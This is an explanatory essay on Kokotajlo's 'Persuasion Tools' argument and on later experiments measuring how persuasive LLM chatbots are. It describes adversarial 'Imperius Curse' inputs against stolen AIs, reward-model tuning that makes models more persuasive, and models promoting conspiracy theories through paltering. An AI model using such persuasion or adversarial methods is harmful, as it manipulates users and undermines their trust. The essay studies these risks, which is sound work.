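# Daniel Kokotajlo's "Persuasion Tools" argument: AI and collective epistemics before AGI

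## What the 2020 post argues

The persuasion tools argument is that AI could harm a society before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Daniel Kokotajlo made the argument in *Persuasion Tools*, posted on 20 November 2020 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. He argued that AI makes it easier to change people's minds, which makes whole societies worse at working out what is true. Such societies handle their problems badly, including the problem of AI.

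Kokotajlo did the work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent large-scale suffering in the future, and at the Polaris Research Institute. He later worked at OpenAI and then founded the AI Futures Project. He discussed the project's scenario, *AI 2027*, with the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025, and explained its newer plan for delaying superintelligence, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on a Lawfare podcast.

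Kokotajlo labels the post "epistemic status: speculation", following a LessWrong custom of telling readers how much weight to put on a text. The label is fair, because he offers reasons, analogies and guesses but no experiments and very little data. He introduces the part on social effects as "hasty speculations".

Kokotajlo opens with three quotations from other LessWrong writers. In one, the computer scientist Wei Dai imagines software that takes any conclusion, including a moral one, and finds the arguments most likely to convince a given audience. Dai wrote that nobody could then join a discussion without "risking their object-level values being hijacked". The user Benquo asks whether most people already live in such a world. If they do, taking an argument at face value is a security hole, and it makes sense to ignore clever arguments and look for hard-to-fake signs that the speaker belongs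 to a friendly group. The remaining quotation, also Dai's, comes from a list of unusual AI doom scenarios: "AI-powered memetic warfare makes all humans effectively insane." (A meme here is any idea that spreads from person to person.) Kokotajlo thinks this scenario is unlikely. His view is closer to Benquo's. He suggests that people have lived in something like the world Benquo describes for millennia, and that better persuasion tools would make the real world resemble it more.

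### What counts as a persuasion tool

Kokotajlo doesn't formally define "persuasion tool", but his examples are all technologies that help someone change what a target believes, values or does. His other main term, "collective epistemology" or collective epistemics, means how well a group or society forms true beliefs and uses them to notice and solve problems. Because the term covers using beliefs as well as forming them, a country full of well-informed people can still have poor collective epistemics if they cannot turn what they know into a decision.

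Persuasion includes more than misinformation. A persuader can use only true statements and choose which ones to present, and Kokotajlo considers selective and biased reporting a much bigger problem than fake news. The message may even be true and useful, as in his example of a chatbot that talks people out of conspiracy theories. Fact-checking would therefore be at best a partial defence.

In the post's argument, a campaign, company, government or movement chooses the goal and uses the tool to pursue it. The argument therefore doesn't require an AI with its own goals, unlike the usual story of AI takeover, in which such a system acts to gain power.

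### The six examples

Kokotajlo uses the term "analyzers" for tools that work out which messages succeed with which audiences. Political campaigns and advertisers already do this with focus groups, demographic data and A/B tests, in which two groups see different versions of a message and the sender keeps the one that performs better. Kokotajlo asks readers to imagine that such analysis keeps improving and guides many more kinds of content.

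Feeders choose what people see. The obvious example is the news feed, but Kokotajlo also includes search engines, which may be more troubling because people use them to check what they have heard elsewhere. One commenter worried that a search engine that understood both its pages and its user could select sources that push in one direction, and that the user would hold the resulting opinion more firmly for having "researched" it. Another commenter argued that Facebook's algorithm is already a powerful tool for persuading people to stay on Facebook. Kokotajlo replied that he had it in mind as a feeder.

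Chatbots talk directly to the people they are meant to persuade. Kokotajlo expected them to run on large language models (LLMs), AIs trained on text that can write and converse. The newest LLM in 2020 was OpenAI's GPT-3. He pictured chatbots with millions of daily users. Their developers would first tune them to hold people's attention and could then retrain them to argue that certain governments are good or certain ideologies true. "Perhaps no one would do this, but I'm not optimistic," he wrote.

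A coach advises its user on what to say next instead of speaking to the target directly. The user gives it the conversation so far and everything else they know about the other person. In May 2021 Kokotajlo added a real example to the post, a *New York Times* tool for persuading people to get vaccinated, and called it a "worrying precedent."

The last two tools, drugs and the "Imperius Curse", are stranger. Drugs would make a person more suggestible. Kokotajlo mentions rumours that scopolamine has this effect, allows that they may be false, and supposes that somebody could invent a drug that does. A mild drug might do little by itself but make a coach more effective. The user would slip it into the target's drink at dinner and then make the request that the coach has rehearsed. The "Imperius Curse", named after a mind-control spell in the Harry Potter novels, is aimed at AIs. It is an adversarial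 example, an input crafted to make a machine-learning system misbehave, in this case by agreeing to a request, adopting an ideology or changing sides in a conflict. An attacker who steals a copy of an AI can try enormous numbers of inputs on it in private and keep whichever works best. The attack presumably would not work on humans, because nobody can copy a human.

The Imperius Curse fits poorly with the rest of the post, which is about what happens to human beliefs. Most of the argument depends on feeders, chatbots and coaches.

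### The argument as four premises

Kokotajlo does not number his steps. Put in order, they come to this:

1. Persuasion tools can become powerful before AGI.
2. They will outpace the defences against them, and they will strengthen ideologies more than they strengthen truth.
3. This lowers collective epistemics across society.
4. Lower collective epistemics makes AI risk harder to handle and brings closer the point of no return, the time after which it is too late to reduce that risk.

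Kokotajlo argues hardest for premise 1. The post lists ten reasons for it, mainly that persuasion improves along with data analysis and language modelling and can do so before AGI.

Kokotajlo supports premise 2 with a mixture of argument and conjecture. The same ten reasons are meant to show that the tools will improve relative to the defences, but he concedes that it is unclear which side has gained so far, and he says almost nothing about what the defences are. For the claim about ideologies he relies on an analogy: ideas compete in a "memetic ecosystem" much as species do in a biological one, and persuasion tools change the environment in favour of ideologies whose followers use them. Followers would use the tools to convert outsiders and to strengthen one another's beliefs. The second use increases what a commenter called stickiness, the difficulty of changing a believer's mind. He thinks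 the opposite outcome, in which every side of a debate has strong argument-making software and the correct side tends to win, is possible but not probable.

The post's support for premise 3 is mostly suggestive. Kokotajlo says ideological strife "gums things up" because partisans suppress science, refuse compromise and miss bargains that would benefit both sides. This is plausible, but he does not estimate how much strife a given amount of persuasion would produce. His evidence that a decline is already under way is an impression that collective epistemology has worsened over the past decade or so, despite Google Search and Wikipedia. He adds that the deterioration could happen locally, among people who work on AI risk or among those they hope to influence, and that this would be "almost as bad". If so, the AI part of the argument could hold without a society-wide decline.

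Premise 4, which Kokotajlo states in one sentence, is that a society worse at noticing and solving problems in general will also be worse at noticing and solving those of AI safety and governance. This is close to true by definition, provided the decline affects the people and institutions that matter for AI.

The idea of a point of no return comes from an earlier post, Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020). He argued there that planning should focus on the day when people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, which may come years before any AI controls anything. He gave three examples. In the first, a developer has contained a superhuman AGI that nobody knows how to make safe, and rivals are about to build and release their own. In the second, weak AIs have spread through the economy and earn so much money that slowing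 down is politically hopeless. In the third, AI is still unimpressive at everything except persuasion, but public life has become so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously. The factions that hold everyone's attention have more money and data, and so better persuasion tools, than the people warning about the risk. Alternatively, the people giving the warning have split up or lost touch with the truth. When Kokotajlo says that persuasion tools "shorten timelines", he means that they leave less time to reduce the risk, not that AI arrives sooner.

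A commenter on the earlier post objected that a point of no return depends on what people can do to prevent the outcome, so it isn't a fact about the world in the way that a date is. For example, when it becomes too late to stop a falling ball from hitting the ground depends on how strong a net someone has. Kokotajlo agreed, and noted that his definition already referred to a particular "we" with a certain amount of influence to lose. He had also written that the loss might be gradual and might have begun years earlier. Premise 4 is therefore easier to defend as a claim that influence shrinks over time than as a claim that it is lost on a particular day.

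Kokotajlo is concerned about more than harm from AI. He calls the whole development an existential risk factor, meaning something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a collapse with no recovery) without being one itself. The same decline could contribute to a third world war, revolutions, sectarian conflict and terrorism. He also speculates about more effective scams and advertising, an advantage for autocracies over democracies, communities that hoard their chat logs as raw material for persuasion, and a self-spreading program that tricks people into giving up secrets as a skilled con artist would. The four premises don't depend on these guesses.

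### How much Kokotajlo claims

Kokotajlo's prediction is milder than the post's epigraphs suggest. He expects progress in persuasion tools to be "gradual and slow", with defences improving too, and the result to be "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one". Near the end he repeats that he doubts the tools will improve suddenly or massively. He doesn't rule out more extreme outcomes, especially during a slow takeoff (a drawn-out transition to very powerful AI), but his argument relies on the moderate scenario. He thinks a small loss of problem-solving ability is worth worrying about when it coincides with large new problems that people have to solve together.

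In a later passage on early progress, Kokotajlo says there is reason to think the balance "may shift heavily" towards persuasion tools before other kinds of transformative AI arrive. This is stronger than his earlier claim of a modest shift. The two are compatible if he sees the heavy shift as possible but expects the modest one, which is probably what he meant. Someone who read only the later passage would get a more alarming thesis.

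Kokotajlo gives 5% credence to the idea that persuasion tools are "the new Cause X" and matter even more than AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. "It probably isn't," he adds. "Cause X" is an effective altruism term for a hugely important cause that people have so far overlooked. The 5% refers to the priority of persuasion tools. He gives no probability for the decline in collective epistemics itself, and he could think it quite likely and still rank it below alignment.

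He also doubts that much can be done. Many people were already warning about filter bubbles and recommendation algorithms, so the field was perhaps not very neglected and his readers might have little influence over it. He asks for forecasting, because if collective epistemics will be noticeably worse by the time AI becomes dangerous, anyone choosing an AI policy strategy now should want to know. A plan that relies on calm public deliberation may not suit those conditions. He adds that readers who care less than he does about alignment, or who expect powerful AI to come later or more slowly, should be more interested in the subject than he is.

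### The dispute over "AI takeover"

On LessWrong, the post's subtitle is "AI takeover without AGI or agency?"; the Center on Long-Term Risk's version has "takeoff" instead of "AGI". A commenter who liked the post objected to the subtitle's wording, saying the effects described looked like an existential risk factor, or a way for some humans to gain power over others, rather than an AI takeover in any normal sense. The commenter could imagine a narrow AI with goals taking over, but not an AI without goals, because it would have no reason to want to.

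Kokotajlo answered that the phrase "was a mistake in retrospect" and that he no longer remembered why he had written it. He guessed that he may have been thinking of the point of no return, of which an AI takeover is only the best-known example, or of a world where an ideology uses AI tools to cement its rule. In that world, AIs would end up bossing everyone around even though they are neither agents nor general intelligences. He then argued for the second reading.

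The post starts with an AGI that has goals and conquers the world purely by talking. It persuades people to maximise the number of paperclips, the field's stock example of a worthless aim. The soldiers, managers, financiers and engineers are all human. Most people would call this an AI takeover because the winners are doing an AI's bidding, even though from outside it looks like one group of people defeating the rest.

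Kokotajlo then removes the agent from the scenario, leaving a group of people who have only a persuasion tool. As a joke, they set it to promote paperclip-maximising and try it on themselves, and it works better than they expected. While still enthusiastic, they decide to keep using the tool on themselves and improving it so that they don't lose interest, as a committed paperclip-maximiser would. Their conviction never lapses, and the group grows and eventually conquers the world. In this version humans do even the planning and strategy, but Kokotajlo still counts it as an AI takeover because, in his view, an AI is causing people to remake the world according to inhuman values.

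He calls this version "super unrealistic", both because people would not play such a joke on themselves and because the tools, at least at first, would be too weak. In the realistic version, some people, perhaps many, will use persuasion tools on themselves to strengthen their faith in whatever they already believe. The tool takes in a "payload", some set of claims and values, and produces a growing faction dogmatically committed to it. Everybody is wrong about something, so every payload will contain errors, and its believers will have made those errors harder to correct. Kokotajlo thinks that even an effect of a few percentage points would make a big difference to society.

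The case works better as an account of a mechanism than as a defence of the subtitle. The paperclip story felt like an AI takeover because the values were alien and no human would have chosen them soberly. In the realistic version, the values are human and the believers already held them, so the commenter's description of it as a risk factor seems to fit better. Kokotajlo partly concedes this, calling it "a non-central case" and saying he does not care about the terminology. The loop is the same under either label. A belief gives its holders a reason to use the tool, the tool strengthens the belief, and this can continue without anyone deceiving anyone.

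## Whether AI becomes a powerful persuader before AGI

Several of Kokotajlo's ten reasons for expecting powerful persuasion tools before AGI concern what persuasion requires. A system can get good at changing minds without being able to do most other human work, and weak versions of most of his tools already existed. Language modelling also seemed to be advancing faster than the rest of AI, which would make decent chatbots possible. Kokotajlo thought a chatbot too stupid to be good company might still make a good coach. Better language models would also make it easier to estimate something as nuanced as a person's ideology. Developers can train a system towards a goal only if they can measure it, so this would let them train directly for ideological change.

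Kokotajlo also guesses that persuasion has a lot of room for growth, because some strategies work only after long refinement on a particular kind of person. No human gets enough attempts to refine them, but a system could learn them from records of millions of conversations. In his made-up example, a tool has learned that people in a certain demographic get flustered when challenged to justify their prejudice against machine consciousness. If the tool then sympathises and changes the subject, half of them accept an argument for machine rights a week later, compared with a tenth otherwise. He adds that such tools learn much faster than old-fashioned propagandists did, which makes it harder for the public to learn to recognise their tactics.

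The remaining reasons are weaker. Kokotajlo notes that balances of this kind shift all the time, as between weapons and armour, and that the printing press and radio arguably favoured persuaders. Another shift would therefore be unsurprising, but this is little evidence of its direction. His impression that public reasoning has got worse is consistent with a shift towards persuasion, but also with many other explanations. He also suggests an "overhang" of tools that nobody has built because they are expensive or immoral, with suggestibility drugs as the main example. Once the price falls far enough, somebody builds one and richer actors rush to improve it. Finally, he argues that small gains matter, since a coach that makes requests 30% more likely to succeed would be a big deal. This lowers the bar for calling a tool powerful but gives no reason to expect stronger tools.

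### How persuasive is "powerful"?

The 2020 post doesn't set a threshold, but Beth Barnes proposed some in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation group METR, drew heavily there on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman.

In her test for "highly competent persuasion", a person is warned that they are about to talk to an AI that can fake realistic images and video and may be lying. They then talk to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if, about half the time, the person comes away trusting it more than any other source of information and keeps doing so for the next few days.

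"Moderately competent persuasion" has two versions, each again with a success rate of about half. The first is a companion bot whose owner fully controls the opinions it expresses. It succeeds if, after some months, its user has an emotional bond with it and it affects their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. The second is an assistant bot that wins trust by being right about everyday things its user can check. The user then relies on it for things they can't check, lets it filter their news and gets locked in to the product.

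Barnes gave highly competent persuasion a 15% chance of being technically possible early enough to matter, and each of the two bots a 30% chance. "Early enough" meant at least a year before AI could do long-range strategic planning, given roughly $100 million of effort on top of general progress. She called the numbers "very made-up".

Her main reason for doubt is that our ancestors gained from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so evolution probably left few easy ways for an untrusted stranger to manipulate us. Historical evidence seemed to support this. MKUltra, the CIA's mind-control programme, achieved little, political canvassing appeared to have small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017.

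Barnes, by contrast, thought persuasion suited machine learning unusually well. A persuader needs to plan over minutes or hours, whereas running a company takes plans that last months, so persuasive AI could arrive several years before AGI. Training data is also easy to buy. She calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats at $20 an hour. Finally, a shortage of human time limits existing persuasion. Friends and spouses probably influence people far more than canvassers do, but campaigns don't have enough people to build such close relationships with everyone they want to persuade.

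The evolutionary argument gives good reason to doubt highly competent persuasion of a target who has been warned and has no history with the persuader. It is weaker when the persuader has been the target's companion for several months. It also concerns important changes in behavior, so it applies less to opinions on subjects such as housing policy, which people can change with almost no consequences for themselves.

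### Kokotajlo's duller scenario

In a comment replying to Barnes, Kokotajlo said even her moderate thresholds were more extreme than what he expected within five years. He described a more mundane scenario, with no exciting chatbots, that could arrive by 2026. In it, AI has made censorship a hundred times cheaper, because one censor with AI assistants can do the work of hundreds. Journalists, speechwriters, officials and technology companies also use AI to write and recommend content, making it twice as effective at moving people along the ideological spectrum as similar content was in 2020. He still considered that world "really dangerous", because it would favour the ideologies backed by the latest tools.

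In late 2021 he also wrote that he wasn't sure chatbots would ever become a big deal. He thought the best persuasion tools were of other kinds, and possibly always would be. This is a little odd, because chatbots play a large part in *What 2026 looks like* (2021), a year-by-year story he had posted that August as the most plausible detailed future he could write. In the story's 2024, developers fine-tune large models to persuade. Campaigns train some of them on polls showing which content moves people towards a given opinion, and chatbots earn reward partly for convincing users to hold "better views". By 2026 the internet has split into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. Mormons have built a separate "Christian Coalition" internet with its own email and social network.

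Much of the rest of the story came true. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and counted 19 as completely correct. With two errors in the published totals corrected, nine others were partly right or ambiguous and seven were wrong. The score is rough, because the grader spent about an hour on it and relied mostly on intuition, but specific technical predictions seemed to do better than those about society. Scott Alexander (2025), in *Introducing AI 2027*, praised the story's accuracy but listed the rise in AI-generated propaganda among the things that "failed to materialize".

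Kokotajlo mostly agrees. In Clara Collier's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), he said of his propaganda forecast, "I basically missed this". He said some of it had happened, but less than he had feared. He was also very uncertain, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results, and said the effect could be as big as he predicted or negligible. The separate internets didn't appear. Chatbots have more users than in his story, which gave them hundreds of millions of regular users in 2026, while the real figure is above a billion.

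The hundredfold and twofold figures are harder to check. Kokotajlo asked for research tracking the cost of censorship and the effectiveness of propaganda over time, and without it nobody can tell whether either figure was close.

The miss counts somewhat against premise 1, but less than it seems to, because premise 1 is about what the tools can do, and Kokotajlo attributes the miss to people's choices about using them. His usual explanation is that governments, companies and campaigns were slow to use the technology, though he told Collier that he now doubts this. He also thinks that it became uncool for technology companies to steer political discussion.

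He also gave a technical explanation, which is harder to reconcile with the 2020 post. A company that wanted to shift its users' views would have to measure whether they were shifting and feed the result back into training. He called this "a substantial technical problem", but in 2020 he had given the ease of measuring ideology as one reason to expect rapid progress.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

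Surveys mostly avoid the measurement problem, because researchers can ask people what they think before and after a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this with 76,977 UK adults, 19 LLMs and 707 political issues.

Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with an LLM instructed to argue for a set position, and rated the statement again. The chats averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average agreement afterwards and that of a control group who had no such conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model.

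The researchers then varied what might make a chatbot more persuasive.

Models trained with more computing power were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase. Among commercial models, though, the developers' own post-training (the further training that shapes how a model behaves) mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size but with different post-training differed by 3.5 points, more than the team would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

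They also tried post-training models specifically for persuasion. Training models to imitate the most successful conversations had almost no effect, but using a reward model worked better. The team trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the other person. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for open-source models, but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. It raised Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

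The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. The team tested eight prompts, some based on well-known theories of persuasion. The most effective was an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence, which produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts for moral reframing (putting the case in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (a style built on listening and personal stories) did worse than the bare instruction.

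Personalization made the models only slightly more persuasive, by 0.43 points on average and by no more than one point with any method. The researchers gave models the participant's starting opinion and their explanation of it, and in some versions added nine facts such as age, gender and party. They also trained models on this information.

The successful changes all increased claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims, true or false, that a persuader makes in a conversation. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions. Changes that increased claim density also tended to make the claims less accurate.

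### AI against people who are good at this

A 10-point effect is hard to interpret without knowing how large an effect a capable human could have in the same text chat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with human persuaders in that setting. In its first three experiments, people discussed one of ten UK policies by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The AIs included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all given the facts-and-evidence prompt.

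The human persuaders had several advantages. One group consisted of the top performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another consisted of debaters who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm, and the typical one had held about 10,000 such conversations.

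| Human persuaders | Preparation and pay | Human effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | No preparation; £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | Three hours of practice; prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research; same prizes | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice; £140 an hour and same prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 |

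The researchers estimated each persuader's effect in the first two experiments, and no human's estimated effect exceeded the AI's. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24% and 34% in the human groups.

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI, read its instructions, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and looked up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

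The debaters had been taking a minute and a half to write replies of about 54 words, while the AI sent 294 words in under a second. The team then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and it tied with the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way.

This is the best evidence that claim density is the mechanism. The limit cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points, about twice the drop in their ratings of how well it understood them. Across the groups of humans and AIs, average claim density predicted persuasive effect very closely, and once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for it, being an AI gave no detectable advantage.

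This evidence isn't conclusive. The limit changed the length and speed of replies as well as the number of claims, and a long, instant, well-organised reply might impress people for reasons other than its claims. Every AI also had instructions to argue from information, so the experiments show how an AI wins with that approach, but not whether another would work as well. The interface probably put the humans at a disadvantage, because they couldn't paste text or start typing before their partner replied. A real campaign could give its staff prepared answers.

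Another study gives more reason for caution about the mechanism. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and two American issues. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, a chatbot raised the share of supporters by 20 percentage points on average, and a short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. (These are changes in how many people supported the policy, so they can't be compared with the points in the table.) The chatbot again had the larger effect, but a seven-turn conversation is a much bigger dose than a video of 30 to 60 seconds. The study therefore compares AI with a standard campaign product rather than with human skill.

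Chen and colleagues used the facts-and-evidence prompt from the *Science* study and found no overall advantage. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11. The team also had another model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Heavy use of sources and numbers had no detectable relationship with persuasion, while suggesting concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest. Persuasion may partly cause those suggestions, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who is already changing their mind. A rating for sources and numbers also isn't a count of claims, so the two sets of results don't necessarily contradict each other. But claim density now looks more like the main reason one well-tested way of arguing works than a general explanation of AI persuasion.

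### Which of the post's reasons hold up

Premise 1 looks right for text conversations about policy. The clearest evidence that persuasion doesn't need general intelligence comes from the smallest system, Llama 3.1 8B, which no one would call AGI. That result also looks a bit like Kokotajlo's overhang, since it took only a reward model and some survey data to make a cheap, public model about 50% more persuasive.

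None of this reaches Barnes's thresholds. The participants weren't warned that they might be talking to a manipulative machine, nobody spent months with a companion, and the researchers measured opinions about policy rather than whom people would trust for the next few days. The results do count against one of her reasons for doubt, that short conversations with strangers hardly move political opinions. Conversations with the AI moved them by about 13 points, though most of the effect had gone by the follow-up months later.

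Kokotajlo's predictions were least accurate about how the tools would work. He imagined a system that could identify which sequence of prompts would fluster a particular demographic. The systems researchers have measured work more by supplying a lot of information quickly. However, the personalization they tested was fairly crude. It drew on a starting opinion, a short explanation and a few demographic facts, while he had in mind records of millions of conversations with similar people. The large chatbot companies may hold records like that, but they would still need to know which conversations had changed anyone's mind.

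Kokotajlo's AI coach hasn't been properly tested either. The debaters studied the AI's advice between conversations, while the coach in his 2020 post gives advice during them. If the AI's main advantages are speed and volume, a human who has to type out its suggestions would lose much of the benefit, and a campaign would do better to let the chatbot talk to the voter directly.

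## Whether persuasion tools favour truth or entrench ideologies

An AI that changes minds easily could leave a society better informed if people with true things to say gain the most from it. Kokotajlo's second premise is that ideologies will gain more from such tools, and that defences won't keep up.

### The memetic ecosystem

Kokotajlo thinks many ideas in the memetic ecosystem are in a rough equilibrium that lasts until the environment changes. Persuasion tools would change that environment by helping ideologies win converts and keep existing members.

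Kokotajlo concedes that the balance of power might stay the same if every ideology had equally good tools, but he expects access to be unequal. Large ideologies have more money and data for building tools, and the tools improve with use, so an early lead tends to grow. He also thinks a movement that centrally standardises its members' beliefs will have fewer schisms. He predicts "a rapid transition to a world with fewer, more powerful ideologies". The word "rapid" fits awkwardly with the gradual, moderate change he forecasts elsewhere in the post.

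The evidence on access is mixed. A small open model was as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o once researchers had trained a reward model for it, so money may not be much of a barrier. In their comparison of AI with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. But they add that power could concentrate even if everyone had the same access, because the companies that supply the models can decide which positions the models will argue for. Kokotajlo had made a similar point in a comment, saying that ideologies in control of the technology platforms would have a significant advantage.

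A commenter suggested that ideologies might become stickier without becoming fewer. Debate would get harder, and people on different sides would trust fewer of the same sources, much as distrust of public health advice fed resistance to masks and vaccines during the Covid pandemic. In an extreme case, society might splinter into groups whose moral views stop developing. Kokotajlo called this a good point and wrote that "perhaps I was wrong to emphasize the change in number of ideologies".

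The amended version is easier to defend. The prediction of fewer ideologies depends on unequal access, because evenly matched tools could cancel out when ideologies compete for converts. They cancel out less fully when each side uses them to keep its existing members.

### The "attractive values" reply

Another commenter doubted that the problem was really about AI. The commenter argued that some values, which they called "attractive", win because people are easily persuaded to adopt them. A new technology may change which values are attractive, but probably not by much, so the values that win under the new conditions are likely to be common already. If they aren't, somebody will introduce them, because in any zero-sum fight over a person's loyalties one side gains by pushing that person towards more attractive values. The commenter didn't expect a movement of paperclip maximisers, because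 its recruiters would lose to people promoting more ordinary human values.

The commenter also questioned whether persuasion is special, since anything that changes how people deliberate can change which values win. Education makes people better at arguing, and few people worry about that. The relevant measure seems to be how good people are at persuasion relative to the other skills that shape the future, and the commenter found it unclear whether AI would make things better or worse on that measure.

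This reply offers limited comfort, because attractive values can be common and still be bad. The commenter granted that if technology helps determine which values win, people have reason to care about which technologies arrive. AI could also be an unusually sharp change, and its effects on values could be permanent, since people who hold the new values would not want to go back.

Kokotajlo agreed about the paperclips and agreed that the subject was memetics more than AI, but he disagreed that the winning values must already be common. Biological evolution takes thousands of years or more to adapt to a new environment. Ideas spread and change much faster, but if technology accelerates and outpaces them, the environment will change before the ideas best suited to it have appeared and spread. He said he didn't know the mathematics of such processes, only that he wasn't convinced society was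 still in equilibrium.

He also denied that most conflicts are zero-sum. Both sides would usually hate some of the same outcomes, and a population holding the most attractive possible values might be one of them, in which case neither side would want to cause it. This is his weaker answer, because rivals often do things that leave both worse off. Two parties might each prefer a calm electorate and still stir up outrage because the other does.

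Kokotajlo doubted that education had recently made people much more rational as a group, and guessed that the internet had outweighed any effect from education. He said he had meant beliefs as well as values. He saw more hope that attractive beliefs would be true, because reality corrects beliefs more readily than values, but he noted that many false beliefs seem attractive too.

### Print, radio and the hope that truth wins

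Kokotajlo doubted that truth would win more often once every side had good argument-making software, because two decades of widespread internet use didn't seem to have had that effect. But he allowed that people might help truth win more often in some fields by setting the rules of debate.

One reader replied that, historically, a few political actors dominate a new medium such as print or radio at first, but other voices then join and a slow public debate begins. The reader argued that this debate favours the truth because people want to know it and because it is the most convincing thing anyone can say. Kokotajlo answered that he had heard people blame the printing press for Europe's religious wars, and radio for helping fascism, communism and genocide (he mentioned Darfur, though the well-known case is Rwanda). He said he had no idea whether the good effects had outweighed the bad.

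Kokotajlo thought that debate favours truth overall in science, business, the stock market and sports betting, but not in religion or politics. A plausible reason is that gamblers lose money when they are wrong, whereas a voter's mistaken view of tariffs has almost no personal consequences. One reader hoped that more reasonable voices would join social media in time, as they had joined earlier media, but Kokotajlo replied that almost the whole world was already on it.

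Both views of print could be right, because they concern different periods. Print could have contributed to generations of religious war and still have improved public knowledge in the long run. The persuasion tools argument requires only that a similar bad period coincide with the arrival of powerful AI.

### Arguing for and against conspiracies

The hopeful view implies that an AI should be more persuasive when it argues for something true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this on 2,724 Americans in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue for or against it. Participants rated how likely the theory was to be true, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation.

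| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.8 | −11.2 |

Without the accuracy instruction, truth had no clear advantage. OpenAI's safeguards didn't help either, as the standard model promoted conspiracies as readily as the altered one. Large shifts did favour truth, though the averages don't show it. With the altered model, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it. But participants rated the AI that argued for the conspiracy as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. They had picked theories they found partly believable, so they may just have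 enjoyed hearing that they might be right.

Afterwards, the people who had heard the false case learned that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. In the experiment with the altered model, their belief then fell by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The harm was therefore reversible, but these people still finished less sceptical than those who had heard only the case against, whose belief fell by 12.1 points. This comparison is rough because the two conversations weren't the same. The correction also came within minutes, from researchers who admitted the deception, and someone misled by a political campaign can't count on a quick correction or an admission.

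The accuracy instruction weakened the case for the false conspiracy theory in two ways. In about 15% of conversations the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it started to but reversed its position as it introduced accurate facts. Those conversations lowered belief in the theory by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, it was about two-thirds less effective than the standard model without the instruction.

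The model could still mislead people with true statements, a practice known as paltering, by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out the context that explained them. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, arguing for a conspiracy raised belief in it by 8 to 13 points, depending on the experiment. This supports Kokotajlo's view that selective reporting is a bigger problem than fake news.

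These experiments suggest that a skilled advocate for a false claim can persuade people when nobody argues back. They don't fully test the hopeful view, because no participant heard two equally capable advocates argue against each other.

### How firmly people hold false beliefs

Stickiness concerns a theory's followers, whose minds are harder to change than those of people who are unsure of it. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied 2,193 Americans who already believed a conspiracy theory, with confidence averaging about 81 out of 100. In the first of two experiments, a conversation with an AI that argued against the theory lowered belief by 10.9 points. The researchers then changed one feature at a time to find out what made it work.

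The only change that made a clear difference was requiring the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning. It used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead, and belief fell by just 3.8 points. Neither presenting the conversation as a debate nor telling the AI to inform people instead of persuading them had a detectable effect. In the second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

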